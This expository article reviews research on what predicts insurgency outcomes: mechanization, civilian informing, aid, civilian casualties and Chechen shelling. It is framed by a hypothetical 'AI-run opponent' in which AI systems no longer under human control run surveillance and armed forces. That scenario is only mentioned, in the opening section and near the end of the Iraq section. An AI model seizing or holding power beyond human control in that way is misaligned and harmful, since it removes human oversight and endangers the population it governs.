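# What predicts whether insurgencies succeed or fail, and whether it would hold against AI-run opponents

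## Insurgencies and how their outcomes are counted

An insurgency is a long, violent struggle that a nonstate group wages against the ruling authority, largely by guerrilla methods. Examples include the Huk rebellion in the Philippines, the Algerian war of independence against France and the Taliban's war against the American-backed government in Kabul. The government or occupying power is called the incumbent, and counterinsurgency is everything the incumbent does to defeat the insurgents, from raids and arrests to amnesties and land reform. Political scientists have compiled data on hundreds of insurgencies going back to 1800 and tested what separates the insurgents who won from those who lost.

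In all of these wars the incumbent was a human government, with soldiers who could desert and a public that could tire of the fighting. An AI-run opponent is a hypothetical adversary in which AI systems that humans no longer control make the decisions and run the surveillance and armed forces. To judge whether the same predictors would hold against such an opponent, we first need to know why human incumbents won and lost.

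### What makes a war an insurgency

*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) lists 286 insurgencies that meet two criteria. The war had to cause at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side, which excludes one-sided massacres. The rebels also had to fight as guerrillas, meaning that they used small, mobile groups to strike and withdraw, avoided direct battle when they could, and tried to win the allegiance of at least some civilians. The allegiance requirement excludes bandits, who raid villagers without seeking their support.

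*Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) treats insurgency as a form of military practice that movements with very different politics can use. The groups that use it are weak. Fearon and Laitin point out that even in wars that killed thousands of civilians, the active rebels often numbered only in the hundreds or low thousands. A government that knew who they were and where to find them could destroy them fairly easily, even with a poor army. So the rebels hide among people who do not report them, and the government struggles to tell them from the civilians around them, a difficulty researchers call the identification problem.

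Many civil wars are not insurgencies. Kalyvas and Balcells (2010) proposed sorting civil wars by how the two sides fight, and *Does Warfare Matter?* (Balcells and Kalyvas 2014) applied the scheme to 147 wars between 1944 and 2004. In a conventional civil war, both sides have heavy weapons and fight pitched battles along clear front lines, as in Libya in 2011, where foreign support and NATO aircraft let the rebels match the government. In an irregular war, their term for an insurgency, lightly armed rebels fight a regular army. In a third type, both sides are weak, as in Liberia, where rival militias fought with light weapons. About 66 percent of major civil wars during the Cold War were irregular, compared with 26 percent of those after 1991. A few wars, such as Vietnam, change type partway through, and Lyall and Wilson include such wars in their data if the guerrilla phase lasted longer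 than the conventional phase.

Unlike insurgents, coup plotters already have enough force to outmatch the government, usually because they command part of its army, so they don't need to rely on villages or fight for years. Balcells and Kalyvas exclude successful coups even where many people died, as in Chile after 1973, because the killing fell short of a war.

Terrorism is harder to separate from insurgency because it is a tactic, violence against civilians meant to frighten a wider audience, which insurgents may use or avoid. A group that uses terrorism with no prospect of holding territory or winning over a population is not an insurgency in the sense above. *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a study of 89 insurgencies by the American policy research organization RAND, notes that defeated insurgencies sometimes splinter into smaller and more violent terrorist organizations. Its example is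 the Real IRA, which broke away from the Provisional IRA during Northern Ireland's peace process.

### Starting, lasting and winning

Researchers study whether these wars start (onset), how long they last (duration) and who wins (outcome). A factor that helps rebels with one of these may not help them with the others. Fearon and Laitin estimate that a country about half covered by mountains, and otherwise typical, had a 13.2 percent chance of a civil war breaking out over a decade, against 6.5 percent for a similar country with no mountains. But Lyall and Wilson, who measured the elevation of the conflict zone itself, found no sign that high ground helped insurgents win.

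Both findings can be true. A band of rebels in the hills may survive its first year, when police would have rounded up the same band on a plain, and its revolt may then grow large enough to enter a dataset as a war. But being hard to find does not by itself make a government in a distant capital concede anything. Also, a study of outcomes includes only wars that started, and rebels who managed to start one on flat ground probably had some other strength that made up for the terrain.

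An insurgency's duration is also a poor measure of its success. In Balcells and Kalyvas's data, irregular wars that had ended lasted 113 months on average and conventional ones 40. But rebels won only 11 percent of the irregular wars, against about 40 percent of the conventional ones. Balcells and Kalyvas suspect that guerrilla war owes its reputation as the weapon of the weak more to how long it lasts than to how it ends. Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009), in *It Takes Two*, give a reason why weak rebels might fight the longest wars. Rebels strong enough to threaten the government militarily tend to get a short war and concessions. Weak rebels who can operate at the edges of the country are beyond the government's reach but cannot force concessions, so the fighting continues.

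Averages are a poor way to study duration, because some wars have not ended yet and these tend to be the long ones. When Balcells and Kalyvas allowed for the unfinished wars, the mean for irregular wars rose from 113 months to 140. The usual remedy is a duration model, also called a hazard model. The hazard is the chance that an ongoing war ends within the next short interval, say a month. If that chance is a steady 1 percent, wars last 100 months on average; at 2 percent they last 50. The model can include an unfinished war without a guess at its end date, because it uses the fact that the war has lasted this long. Holding terrain, population, income, foreign support and other factors equal, Balcells and Kalyvas estimate that irregular wars last about two and a half times as long as conventional ones. In a second dataset, for which they had no figures on foreign support, they estimate that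 irregular wars last a little over twice as long.

In these models, a factor that raises the hazard makes wars shorter. The basic model treats every ending alike, whether the government or the insurgents won, so it cannot show whether time favors the government. The evidence on that question conflicts. RAND found a median length of ten years and a weak tendency for governments to do better the longer a war went on. Balcells and Kalyvas found that longer wars ended less often in a government victory and more often in a draw.

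### Wins, draws and losses

Lyall and Wilson code each outcome from the incumbent's side. A win means the incumbent defeated the insurgents militarily and destroyed their organization, or the war ended without any political concession to them. The Philippine government's defeat of the Huks, a communist-led peasant rebellion that ran from 1946 to 1951, counts as a win.

In a draw, the incumbent concedes some of the insurgents' demands and neither side gets everything it wanted. For example, Colombia's M-19 guerrillas voluntarily gave up their weapons in exchange for taking part in politics as a legal party, and the government stayed in place.

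An incumbent loses when it gives in to all or nearly all of the insurgents' demands, which may include independence or the removal of the country's leaders. By this standard, the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan and the United States lost in Vietnam.

These codes record who got what politically, not who won on the battlefield. An incumbent may win almost every engagement and still lose the war. The standard example is France in Algeria. Lyall and Wilson note that the FLN insurgents were militarily ineffectual but swayed French domestic politics and won Algeria's independence. Coding by political result also lets researchers test whether stronger armies win, which would be true by definition if "winning" meant military superiority.

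RAND used a similar scheme but added a category for wars that were inconclusive or still going on, which covered 16 of its 89 cases. Of the other 73, governments won 28 (about 38 percent), insurgents won 26, and 19 had mixed results.

### The fall in incumbent win rates

According to Lyall and Wilson, the Great Powers (Britain, France, Russia and the other leading military states of each period) defeated insurgents in about 81 percent of cases before the First World War and in only 40 percent after it. The success rate of all other states fell from 80 percent to 33 percent. Incumbents did best in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. The similarity of the two declines counts against any explanation that applies only to large empires or only to weak new states.

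These figures count draws as losses, so the decline is in the share of complete incumbent victories. Some of it could come from governments striking more bargains, with little increase in outright insurgent victories. The share also depends heavily on which wars researchers include and how they code them. Using an adjusted version of Lyall and Wilson's own outcome codes, Balcells and Kalyvas find that incumbents won 66 percent of irregular wars between 1944 and 2004, and that another 22 percent ended in draws.

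Still, there was a decline, and it is hard to explain because so much else changed at once. Armies put their soldiers into trucks and tanks. Empires broke up into new states, many of them weak, and the new borders gave rebels somewhere to retreat to. Nationalism spread, more governments became accountable to voters, and rival powers armed each other's rebels. Each of these developments has scholars who think it explains the decline, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

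### Odds, controls and confidence intervals

Much of the argument over these explanations is statistical and uses odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. For the Great Powers before the First World War, the odds of winning were 0.81 divided by 0.19, or about 4.3, a little over four wins for every failure. Afterwards they were 0.40 divided by 0.60, or about 0.67, two wins for every three failures. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another.

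| | Odds of winning before the First World War | Odds after it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Powers | 4.3 | 0.67 | 6.4 |
| Other states | 4.0 | 0.49 | 8.1 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The earlier Great Powers were about twice as likely to win, 81 percent against 40, but the odds ratio is 6.4. Odds ratios can differ widely from ratios of probabilities when an event is common, and nearly match them when it is rare, as the outbreak of a civil war is. Fearon and Laitin find that $1,000 less in income per person goes with 41 percent higher odds of a war starting in a given year. For a country of median income, that would raise the annual risk from roughly 1.2 percent to 1.6.

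A regression compares cases that are alike in other respects. The researcher records each case's outcome and every feature that might matter, and a computer finds the weights on those features that best fit all the outcomes together. The weight on one feature estimates the difference it makes among cases that match on the rest, which researchers call controls. An apparent effect can disappear when controls are added. Ethnically diverse countries have had more civil wars, and the link looks strong on its own. But it disappears once Fearon and Laitin control for income, because diverse countries tend to be poorer and poor countries have more wars.

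The fall in incumbents' win rates, however, largely remained after Lyall and Wilson controlled for other factors. Their comparison of wars before and after 1917, with no controls, translates into odds of winning about 6.7 times as high for the earlier incumbents. When they controlled for foreign support to the insurgents, the incumbent's power and type of government, whether it was a foreign occupier, the terrain, the distance from the capital and the Cold War, the ratio dropped only to about 5.9. These factors, at least as Lyall and Wilson measured them, therefore account for little of the shift. The date alone doesn't explain the rest, and Lyall and Wilson themselves call this before-and-after marker a blunt indicator.

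The figure of 5.9 is an estimate from 286 wars, and a confidence interval shows how far off chance alone might have put it. The method for calculating a 95 percent interval would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Here the interval runs from about 1.8 to 19, so the earlier incumbents almost certainly did better, but 286 wars are too few to show whether their advantage was modest or enormous. When an interval for an odds ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect. Fearon and Laitin estimate that a country in separate pieces, as Pakistan was before 1971, had about 1.6 times the odds of a civil war starting, but the interval runs from 0.9 to 2.7, so the estimate is not reliable evidence of an effect.

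The interval accounts only for chance. If a researcher has miscoded the wars or left out something important, the whole range may be too high or too low. The interval also can't show whether one thing caused another. Insurgents with a foreign sponsor win more often, but RAND cautions that some of them may have been on course to win anyway. A sponsor would have good reason to choose those groups.

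## The case that machine-heavy armies lose to insurgents

Lyall and Wilson attribute the fall in incumbents' win rates to the way armies have equipped and supplied themselves since the First World War. They focus on mechanization, the number of armored or motorized vehicles an army has relative to its soldiers. They argue that an army with many vehicles and few soldiers on foot learns too little about the local people to identify the insurgents among them.

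### How an army loses touch with civilians

Until the First World War, armies took most of their food, water and fodder from the places where they fought, by buying, requisitioning or looting it. Lyall and Wilson call this foraging. It was often brutal, but soldiers who had to find grain in every district also had to learn who held power there, who was at odds with whom, and enough of the language to get by. These armies had few machines to run and repair, so most of their men were infantry and could stay in the contested areas. This local knowledge let them use selective violence, meaning force aimed at particular people because of what they did, though the amount of killing could still be very large. Knowing the area also helped them find collaborators, divide the rebels and raise local units to fight them.

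From the 1870s, railways let European armies bring more of their supplies from home. Lyall and Wilson date the full break from local supply to the First World War battle of Cambrai in November 1917, where British forces combined tanks, aircraft and artillery against the German lines. The new armies relied on speed and armor to protect soldiers from modern weapons, and they needed fuel and spare parts that villages could not supply. These had to come from home, through long supply lines and large bases. By the time of the Iraq war, the US Army was importing fast food as well.

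A machine-heavy army meets fewer civilians. Its vehicles need crews and mechanics, which leaves fewer soldiers to walk through villages. The vehicles keep to the roads and cover a lot of ground, so a village may see a column pass and then see nobody for days. Because the soldiers sleep on a distant base, a villager thinking of informing on the insurgents has to wonder who will protect the family afterwards. Lyall and Wilson cite Vietnam, where American assessments routinely rated hamlets guarded full-time by marines on foot as more politically reliable than similar hamlets guarded by the army's mechanized units.

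Lyall and Wilson call the result "information starvation" and think it reinforces itself. Soldiers who can't tell insurgents from bystanders punish both, so staying out of the war no longer keeps people safe, and joining the insurgents for protection becomes reasonable. Insurgents can speed this up by provoking the army into overreacting in places the insurgents don't yet control. With poor information, the army's commanders are also slow to notice that they are failing, and by the time they do, the insurgents may already be well established.

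### The evidence from 286 wars

To test this, Lyall and Wilson needed wars from before and after the change. They took cases from four existing datasets and, because most of those datasets begin in 1945, searched military encyclopedias for earlier ones. Their 286 insurgencies run from 1800 to 2005, and 135 of them appear in none of the four datasets. They say the 105 from before 1900 are surely an undercount, since some rebels were wiped out along with their societies and left little record. Those missing wars would be government victories, so including them would make the later decline in the government win rate look steeper.

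For the 167 wars after 1917, they measured mechanization directly by dividing the number of soldiers in the incumbent's armed forces by its number of tanks, armored personnel carriers, scout cars and similar vehicles. They used figures from the year before the war so that the fighting could not affect them. They then sorted the wars by this ratio into four groups of roughly equal size.

The statistical method is an ordered logit, a regression for outcomes with a natural order, here loss, draw and win. For 1918 to 2005 the coefficient on mechanization is -0.30 per step. This is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so each step up the scale multiplies the odds of a win by $e^{-0.30}$, or about 0.74. Moving three steps, from the lowest to the highest, multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.90}$, or about 0.41. The last column of the table shows the effect if the least mechanized armies won 30 percent of their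 wars, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Step | Soldiers per vehicle | Odds of a win, relative to step 1 | Chance of a win, if step 1 has 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 834 | 1 | 30 percent |
| 2 | 288 to 833 | 0.74 | 24 percent |
| 3 | 109 to 287 | 0.55 | 19 percent |
| 4 | 11 to 108 | 0.41 | 15 percent |

Lyall and Wilson report that moving from step 1 to step 4 cuts the chance of an incumbent win by 50 percent, which agrees with this arithmetic. But their standard error implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.93 for the three-step odds ratio, so the true effect could be very large or quite small.

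Some of their other effect sizes can't be right as stated, because a probability can't fall by more than 100 percent. They report a 61 percent fall for wars since 1945, with an interval from 3 to 116 percent, and an 89 percent fall for the change from foraging to machine war, with an interval from 33 to 155 percent. Even the 89 percent is too high for their own model, in which incumbents in the machine era had about 17 percent of the odds that earlier incumbents had. A probability never falls by a larger proportion than the odds do, so the drop could be 83 percent at most. These errors don't affect the signs of the coefficients, but the percentages are only rough guides.

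Stronger support for the argument comes from comparing armies within the same decade. Mechanization might have risen alongside whatever was really hurting incumbents, so Lyall and Wilson added a separate term for each decade. Heavily mechanized armies still did worse than lightly mechanized ones fighting in the same ten years. In three further checks, which allowed for differences between regions, for countries with unusually good or bad records, and for newly independent states, the coefficient on mechanization stayed between -0.29 and -0.43. All of these estimates also control for the rival explanations that Lyall and Wilson could measure, such as foreign support.

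Two further results fit the idea that incumbents lack information more than strength. Before 1918, governments with a larger share of the world's industrial and military resources won more often. After that, the advantage mostly disappears from the estimates, although it returns in the model that measures mechanization by helicopters. Since 1945, incumbents have also done worse where people in the war zone speak more languages. Each additional language is associated with about 5 percent lower odds of winning, which would make sense if soldiers can't learn from civilians they can't talk to.

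Still, the index only partly captures what the theory describes. It leaves out trucks, although long supply lines are central to the argument. It also describes a country's whole army, so a government that kept its tanks at home and sent infantry to the war would still count as highly mechanized.

The number of helicopters used in a war is a measure closer to the battlefield. Since 1945, incumbents that used more than 25 won 4 of 32 wars (12.5 percent), while those that used fewer or none won 41 of 103 (about 40 percent). The gap remains with controls, at an odds ratio of about 0.27. But unlike the vehicle count, helicopter use is measured during the war itself, and a government may send helicopters because the war is already long and going badly, which could explain some of the gap.

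Before tanks, incumbents that supplied their troops by railway also did worse than those that only foraged. They used railways in 22 of the 119 wars before the mechanized era, and averaged 1.41 on a scale from 0 for a loss to 2 for a win, compared with 1.68 for the foragers. Lyall and Wilson estimate that railways cut the chance of victory by 18 percent, but the interval runs from a 45 percent fall to a 2 percent rise, so this is weak support.

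### Two American divisions in Iraq

None of these regressions measures information directly, so Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions that occupied neighboring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division was, despite its name, the most heavily mechanized unit in the US Army, with 1,690 tanks and other armored vehicles for 17,000 soldiers. The 101st Air Assault Division had 20,000 soldiers and 296 vehicles, mostly unarmored Humvees. Both divisions belonged to the same army and served the same government in the same war, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries.

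The 101st centered its work on foot patrols. It sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, nearly all on foot, and 40 to 90 of them included Iraqi forces who knew the language. The larger task force that included the 4th Infantry Division had 35,000 soldiers but averaged 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles that the soldiers did not leave. Relative to its size, the 101st ran more than twice as many. Vehicles leave fewer soldiers free to patrol on foot, because a tank takes four to operate and some soldiers have to guard the vehicles when others get out.

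Soldiers of the 101st also handed out the number of an anonymous tip line, and their commanders built relationships with tribal leaders. According to the division's records, weekly tips from Iraqis rose from none in May 2003 to about 150 by September and 370 by January 2004. Lyall and Wilson give no such count for the 4th Infantry Division. Their argument centers on the difference in the information the two divisions gathered, which they support with patrol rates, arrests and what soldiers told them.

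| | 101st Air Assault Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Helicopters | 161 | 96 |
| People in its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |

Relative to population, the 4th Infantry Division arrested nearly six times as many people, almost 10,000 over its tour. The army's inspector general found that the division was "grabbing whole villages" because soldiers could not tell who mattered (Ricks 2006, *Washington Post*). An officer working for the occupation authority told Ricks that men came out of detention as supporters of the insurgency, the spiral that Lyall and Wilson describe. Lyall and Wilson also cite a complaint that few of the division's raids captured any insurgents or weapons. According to Ricks, the complaint came from a soldier attached to the artillery brigade and concerned only that brigade, and the soldier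 later conceded that some of the charges were hearsay. The division's commander, Raymond Odierno, told Ricks that the picture of the division as killing wantonly and abusing prisoners was "totally false". Odierno had earlier admitted some initial mistakes but said that the division adapted quickly.

The 101st recorded about five attacks a day. The average for American army divisions in Iraq was about 25, and the 4th Infantry Division had the highest known rate. Lyall and Wilson say that attacks on the 4th accelerated sharply after the summer of 2003 and conclude that the division fueled the insurgency. In the US Department of Defense's *4th Infantry Division Commanding General's Briefing from Iraq* (2004), Odierno told reporters in January that attacks had been falling since a peak in November. Both accounts allow for a rise in the autumn but differ on what followed. Odierno also said that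 Iraqis had brought in much more accurate information since the capture of Saddam Hussein in December. If so, a division full of tanks could get tips once civilians believed that the old regime was finished. But Odierno was defending his division's record, and he also predicted some normality within six months, which did not come.

The two divisions' areas differed in how hostile they were from the start. The 4th Infantry Division held Tikrit, Saddam's home region, where many of the old army's generals lived. The 101st had a larger and more rugged area with 110,000 demobilized soldiers, but it also worked alongside Kurds who had opposed Saddam. The city of Sharqat allows a fairer comparison, because a river divided it between the two divisions. The 101st regularly patrolled the eastern half on foot, while the 4th Infantry Division visited the western half only occasionally, in vehicles. As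 lawlessness grew in the west, the mayor asked for the whole city to come under the 101st, but the occupation authority refused. The episode is telling, but it covers only one city, and Lyall and Wilson's source for it is an interview with one American major.

Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive, not definitive. Wilson had been a strategist for the 101st's commander, David Petraeus, many of the records came from that division, and the survey of soldiers had only 25 respondents. The comparison also doesn't fit well with their statistics. They equate the gap between the divisions with a move from 1 to 2 on their scale, but with 10 and 68 soldiers per vehicle, both divisions belong at or beyond its most mechanized step. The successful division also had far more helicopters, which they count as a sign of mechanization in their statistical analysis. Its decisions to patrol on foot,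 open a tip line and court tribal leaders may have mattered as much as its equipment. Van Wie and Jacob Walden, who later studied American and British units in Iraq, argue that researchers should always consider an army's equipment together with how commanders use it.

Lyall and Wilson also report that the 101st lost 84 soldiers and the 4th Infantry Division 34, and infer a tradeoff in which soldiers who leave their armor learn more but die more often. But *Petraeus Cites Highs and Lows of Iraqi Deployment* (Miles 2004) gives the 101st's losses as 60, including 17 who died when two helicopters collided. *4th Inf. Div. Rededicates Wall of Honor* (Molinaro 2007) reports that the 4th Infantry Division's memorial for the same deployment honored 83 soldiers and one civilian employee. The counts may not cover exactly the same units, but they reverse the order, so this case does not clearly support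 the tradeoff.

The 101st's success was also short-lived, because its knowledge depended on personal trust and was lost when the soldiers who had earned that trust left. Its officers noticed that they got much less information near the end of their tour, as Iraqis who expected them to leave cut their ties and did not yet trust the replacements. Wilson (2007), in *Thinking beyond War*, calls what followed in northern Iraq a "transition failure".

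Lyall and Wilson conclude from their interviews that there are "no technological shortcuts" to this kind of local knowledge. An AI-run opponent would severely test that claim. An army with no human soldiers would have the least local knowledge if it can come only from people who talk to and trust each other, but having few soldiers on foot would be less of a handicap if cameras, intercepted messages and software can supply that knowledge.

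### Why armies kept mechanizing

If vehicles make governments more likely to lose to insurgents, we need to explain why armies kept buying them. One common explanation is military culture, in which officers treat counterinsurgency as a sideshow and win promotion by preparing for large battles. Lyall and Wilson accept that this happens but doubt that it is the root cause, because armies with very different institutions have all mechanized. In their data, mechanization has almost no correlation with how democratic a country is (-0.03) or how powerful it is (0.02).

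Another answer is that states copy the strongest armies because they fear conquest. Lyall and Wilson object that mechanization sped up after 1945, when violent conquest of whole states had become rare. Many states that bought tanks also faced more pressing threats from rebels at home than from foreign armies. These objections do not fully rule out the explanation, since conquest might be rare partly because states are well armed.

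Lyall and Wilson suggest that armies stayed mechanized because of industry and prestige. Industrial countries had built factories and weapons programs around machine warfare, two world wars seemed to prove its value, and each new investment made it harder to change course. Poorer countries then adopted the same model because it had become the standard for a modern army. The United States and the Soviet Union rebuilt their clients' armies to resemble their own, and new states bought tanks partly to show that they belonged to international society. Afghanistan, Angola, Algeria and Yemen ended up at least as mechanized as Britain or Germany. Lyall and Wilson do not test this interpretation, but it would explain why repeated defeats changed so little.

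They recommend more infantry, better training in languages and local knowledge, more supplies bought near the fighting, and small bases spread among the population, but not a return to foraging. They expect governments to resist because all of these changes put soldiers in more danger.

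## The case that civilians' information decides local fights

Lyall and Wilson's account of mechanized armies rests on an older idea, that an incumbent can find insurgents only if civilians tell it who and where they are. Other researchers have tested it within single wars by comparing districts, villages and the areas around cellphone towers. Their studies have thousands of observations, while cross-national studies have a few hundred. But most of these within-war studies measure the number of attacks, not who won.

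### Control, information and selective violence

Much of this work builds on *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), in which Stathis Kalyvas argues that civilians tend to inform for the side that controls the place where they live, whatever they thought of that side when the war began. An army can protect the people who talk to it only if it stays in their village day and night. Once informants have named people who help the enemy, the army can use selective violence against those people, which frightens others out of helping the enemy and so extends the army's control. Indiscriminate violence doesn't give people this reason to comply, because it also hits those who stayed out of the war.

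The theory also implies that selective killings should be most common where one side dominates without fully controlling the area. Where control is complete, the enemy's helpers have mostly fled or changed sides. Where the two sides are evenly matched, there are plenty of suspects, but few people dare to name them because the other side could take revenge the next night. Kalyvas found that killings in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, largely followed this pattern in 1943 and 1944, with few selective killings in the most contested villages.

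### A model of the decision to inform

In *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011) built a mathematical model of civilians' decision to inform. Unlike Kalyvas, they assume that civilians can inform anonymously, so an army doesn't have to control a village before anyone there will talk. The model has three players: rebels who want to hurt the government, a government that wants to limit the damage at the lowest cost, and a local community that knows who the rebels are.

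The government chooses what level of local services, such as clinics and clean water, to provide ($g$) and how hard to fight the rebels ($m$). At the same time, the rebels choose how much violence to attempt ($v$). The community sees what both have done and decides whether to inform. Its decision also depends on how much it dislikes living under the government ($n$), which the government and the rebels can only guess.

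If the government gains control, the community gets the services but has to live under a government it may dislike, so it receives $g - n$. If the rebels gain control, the government withdraws its services and the community suffers from the fighting, a loss of $v$. The community therefore informs when $g - n > -v$, which is the same as

$$n < g + v.$$

Rebel violence, like government services, makes informing more attractive to civilians. Rebels who attack too much can lead even a community that is unfriendly to the government to cooperate with it.

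The government's chance of gaining control is $p = h(m) \times i$. Here $i$ is 1 if the community informs and 0 if it doesn't, and $h(m)$ rises from 0 toward 1 as the government puts in more effort. Because the two terms multiply, the government needs both tips and the ability to act on them. The model leaves out any substitute for informers, which AI surveillance might provide.

The rebels choose the $v$ that maximizes $A(v)(1-p) - B(v)$, where $A$ is the damage their attacks do if they succeed and $B$ is what the rebels give up to carry them out. To see how services affect this choice, suppose that $n$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, that a government that receives tips gains control 60 percent of the time, that $A(v) = v$ and that $B(v) = 0.04v^2$. With these invented numbers, the rebels do best by choosing $v = 5 - 0.3g$.

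| Services ($g$) | Violence attempted ($v$) | Chance that the community informs | Chance of government control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 64 percent | 38 percent |
| 4 | 3.8 | 78 percent | 47 percent |

When services double, the rebels attempt about 14 percent less violence, because more of their attacks would fail. The damage they can expect to do falls by about a quarter.

Aid reduces violence in this model only if people lose it when the rebels take over. If a village would keep its clinic whoever won, the clinic would give nobody a reason to inform on the rebels. This assumption matched American military policy. In a 2010 survey of 210 officers and officials who ran such projects in Afghanistan, 61 percent said they would halt a project if local people increased their support for antigovernment groups. The model also implies that each dollar of aid should reduce violence more when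 soldiers know what a community wants.

Berman and colleagues extended the model to cover harm to civilians and retaliation. When government forces kill more bystanders, the community will put up with more rebel violence before it informs. The same happens when rebels become better at finding and punishing informers.

### Reconstruction money

To test the prediction about aid, Berman and colleagues used records of 168,730 attacks on Iraqi forces and the American-led Coalition. They followed each of Iraq's 104 districts in half-year periods from 2004 to 2008. The aid came almost entirely from the Commander's Emergency Response Program, which gave American officers money for local projects, about $3 billion in all.

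Districts that received more of this money had more attacks, as one would expect if commanders spent most where the fighting was worst. Berman and colleagues therefore compared changes in spending with changes in attacks within each district. They found that an extra dollar per resident was associated with about 1.1 fewer attacks per 100,000 residents over the half-year.

The effect appears only from 2007 on, when each dollar spent per resident was associated with about 1.6 fewer attacks per 100,000 residents each half-year. At the five-year average of $10.56 per resident, that would mean about 17 fewer attacks, compared with an average of 59. Per dollar, projects of $50,000 or less had more than five times the effect of the program as a whole, and officers close to the community had much more freedom to choose them. The much larger sums that the United States spent through other reconstruction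 programs showed no such benefit.

In early 2007 American forces moved from large bases outside Baghdad to more than 60 outposts around the city, and units across Iraq patrolled more on foot. Berman and colleagues think this helped officers learn what people needed, which fits both their model and Lyall and Wilson's argument. But having more soldiers on the streets could also have reduced attacks directly. Berman and colleagues had no direct measure of military effort in each district, so they used spending on large projects, which need more guards, as a proxy. Small projects kept most of their estimated effect after accounting for this spending, but such an indirect measure can't rule out the possibility that the extra soldiers reduced attacks.

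Aid has a weaker record in Afghanistan. Lyall, Zhou and Imai ran a randomized trial with 2,597 at-risk young people in Kandahar (*Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*). Vocational training alone had little effect on which side they supported. Cash alone raised support for the government at first, but that support then fell sharply. The trial measured attitudes, not tips, so it doesn't test the model directly, but it does count against the simpler idea that money buys loyalty.

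### Harm to civilians

In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro (2012) studied what happens after fighting kills bystanders. They compared about 26,000 district-weeks in Iraq between 2004 and 2009, using civilian deaths compiled by Iraq Body Count, a nonprofit that draws on media, hospital and morgue reports. After accounting for how violent each district had been, they treated the remaining differences in civilian deaths as largely random, because two firefights may be equally intense and a stray round may hit someone at home in only one of them.

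Attacks rose in the week after Coalition forces killed civilians and fell in the week after insurgents killed civilians. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the main regression, each civilian killed by the Coalition led to only 0.0027 more attacks per 100,000 people. When Condra and Shapiro compared district-weeks with similar recent histories of violence, they got 0.16, about sixty times as much. By that estimate, a typical incident with two deaths would lead to 0.9 extra attacks in an average district of 277,000 people.

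For killings by insurgents, the second method gave only 0.019 fewer attacks per death, and the confidence interval includes zero. Condra and Shapiro say a typical incident of this kind leads to 3.6 fewer attacks in a mixed Sunni and Shia district of 560,000 people, but their figures imply about 0.4.

The pattern by type of attack suggests that information was part of the reason. Reactions to both sides' killings appeared in gun attacks and roadside bombings, which neighbors may see insurgents preparing. At least one of those reactions was missing in rocket attacks, which insurgents can launch from far away, and in suicide bombings. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2021) later provided more direct evidence from declassified records of tips to Coalition forces. Iraqis gave fewer tips after government forces killed civilians and more after insurgents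 did.

Civilian deaths also led to more attacks in Afghanistan, but apparently for a different reason. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) found no immediate rise in attacks there, which they took as evidence against a loss of tips as the cause. They concluded that the deaths helped insurgents recruit. RFE/RL reported Shapiro as saying that avoiding two incidents that harmed civilians meant one fewer attack in an average district over the next six weeks.

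Civilians don't always judge the two sides by the same standard. For *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013), Lyall, Blair and Imai surveyed people in 204 villages in five mostly Pashtun provinces of Afghanistan, the heartland of the Taliban insurgency. Asking villagers directly whether they support the Taliban is dangerous and produces unreliable answers, so the interviewers asked about policy proposals. They told some respondents, chosen at random, that the Taliban backed a proposal, and told others that the NATO-led force did. The difference in approval shows what people think of the endorser. Villagers harmed by the NATO-led force supported it less and the Taliban more, but villagers harmed by the Taliban did not support the NATO-led force any more.

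Condra and Shapiro found a similar limit in Iraq, where insurgents suffered no clear setback after killing civilians in Sunni areas, their main base of support. The model can account for this, because a community with a high enough $n$ stays silent despite much rebel violence. But a foreign army then can't count on that violence to turn civilians into informers.

### Random shelling in Chechnya

*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) provides the hardest evidence to reconcile with this argument. Russian artillery in Chechnya practiced "harassment and interdiction", which Siroky and Dzutsati describe as barrages of varying length, at random intervals and on random days, without evidence of enemy movement. Lyall matched villages that the Russians shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that they did not shell, and compared how the number of insurgent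 attacks changed in each group. Attacks in the shelled villages fell by 24 percent relative to the others. Deadlier shelling did not provoke more attacks either.

This comparison is fair only if chance decided which villages the Russians shelled. *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009), a Duck of Minerva blog post, questions whether armies fire truly at random. If the gunners favored villages where the insurgents were already weakening, some of the fall in attacks would have happened anyway.

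Even if the finding is right, it doesn't show that shelling made villagers cooperate. Kalyvas's reasoning implies that it wouldn't, because a village that informed on the rebels could still be shelled the next day. Attacks could also have fallen because people fled, or because the rebels lost food and shelter or moved elsewhere. Revenge may also take time. Ethnographic research in Chechen villages found that random violence did lead to insurgent activity in the same area, but only after six months or more.

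The amount of violence may also matter. Zhukov (2023) argues that above some threshold of violence, a government destroys the opposition faster than it can recover. Civilians then conclude that supporting the rebels is the more dangerous choice, even if the government is doing most of the killing. Below the threshold, repression provokes more resistance. Zhukov finds evidence of this threshold in Chechnya and across countries. If Iraq and Afghanistan were below it and the shelled Chechen villages were above it, the studies would not contradict each other. But it is easy to explain any single case this way after the fact, by placing it on whichever side of the threshold fits the outcome.

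### Cellphones

Cellphones let villagers report insurgents without anyone seeing them talk to a soldier. They also let insurgents coordinate ambushes and set off bombs from a distance, so it isn't obvious which side gains more. Insurgents seem to have disagreed about this too. Insurgents in Iraq spared the phone network and threatened companies that were slow to build it, while the Taliban ordered companies to switch off their towers at night so that villagers couldn't call in tips.

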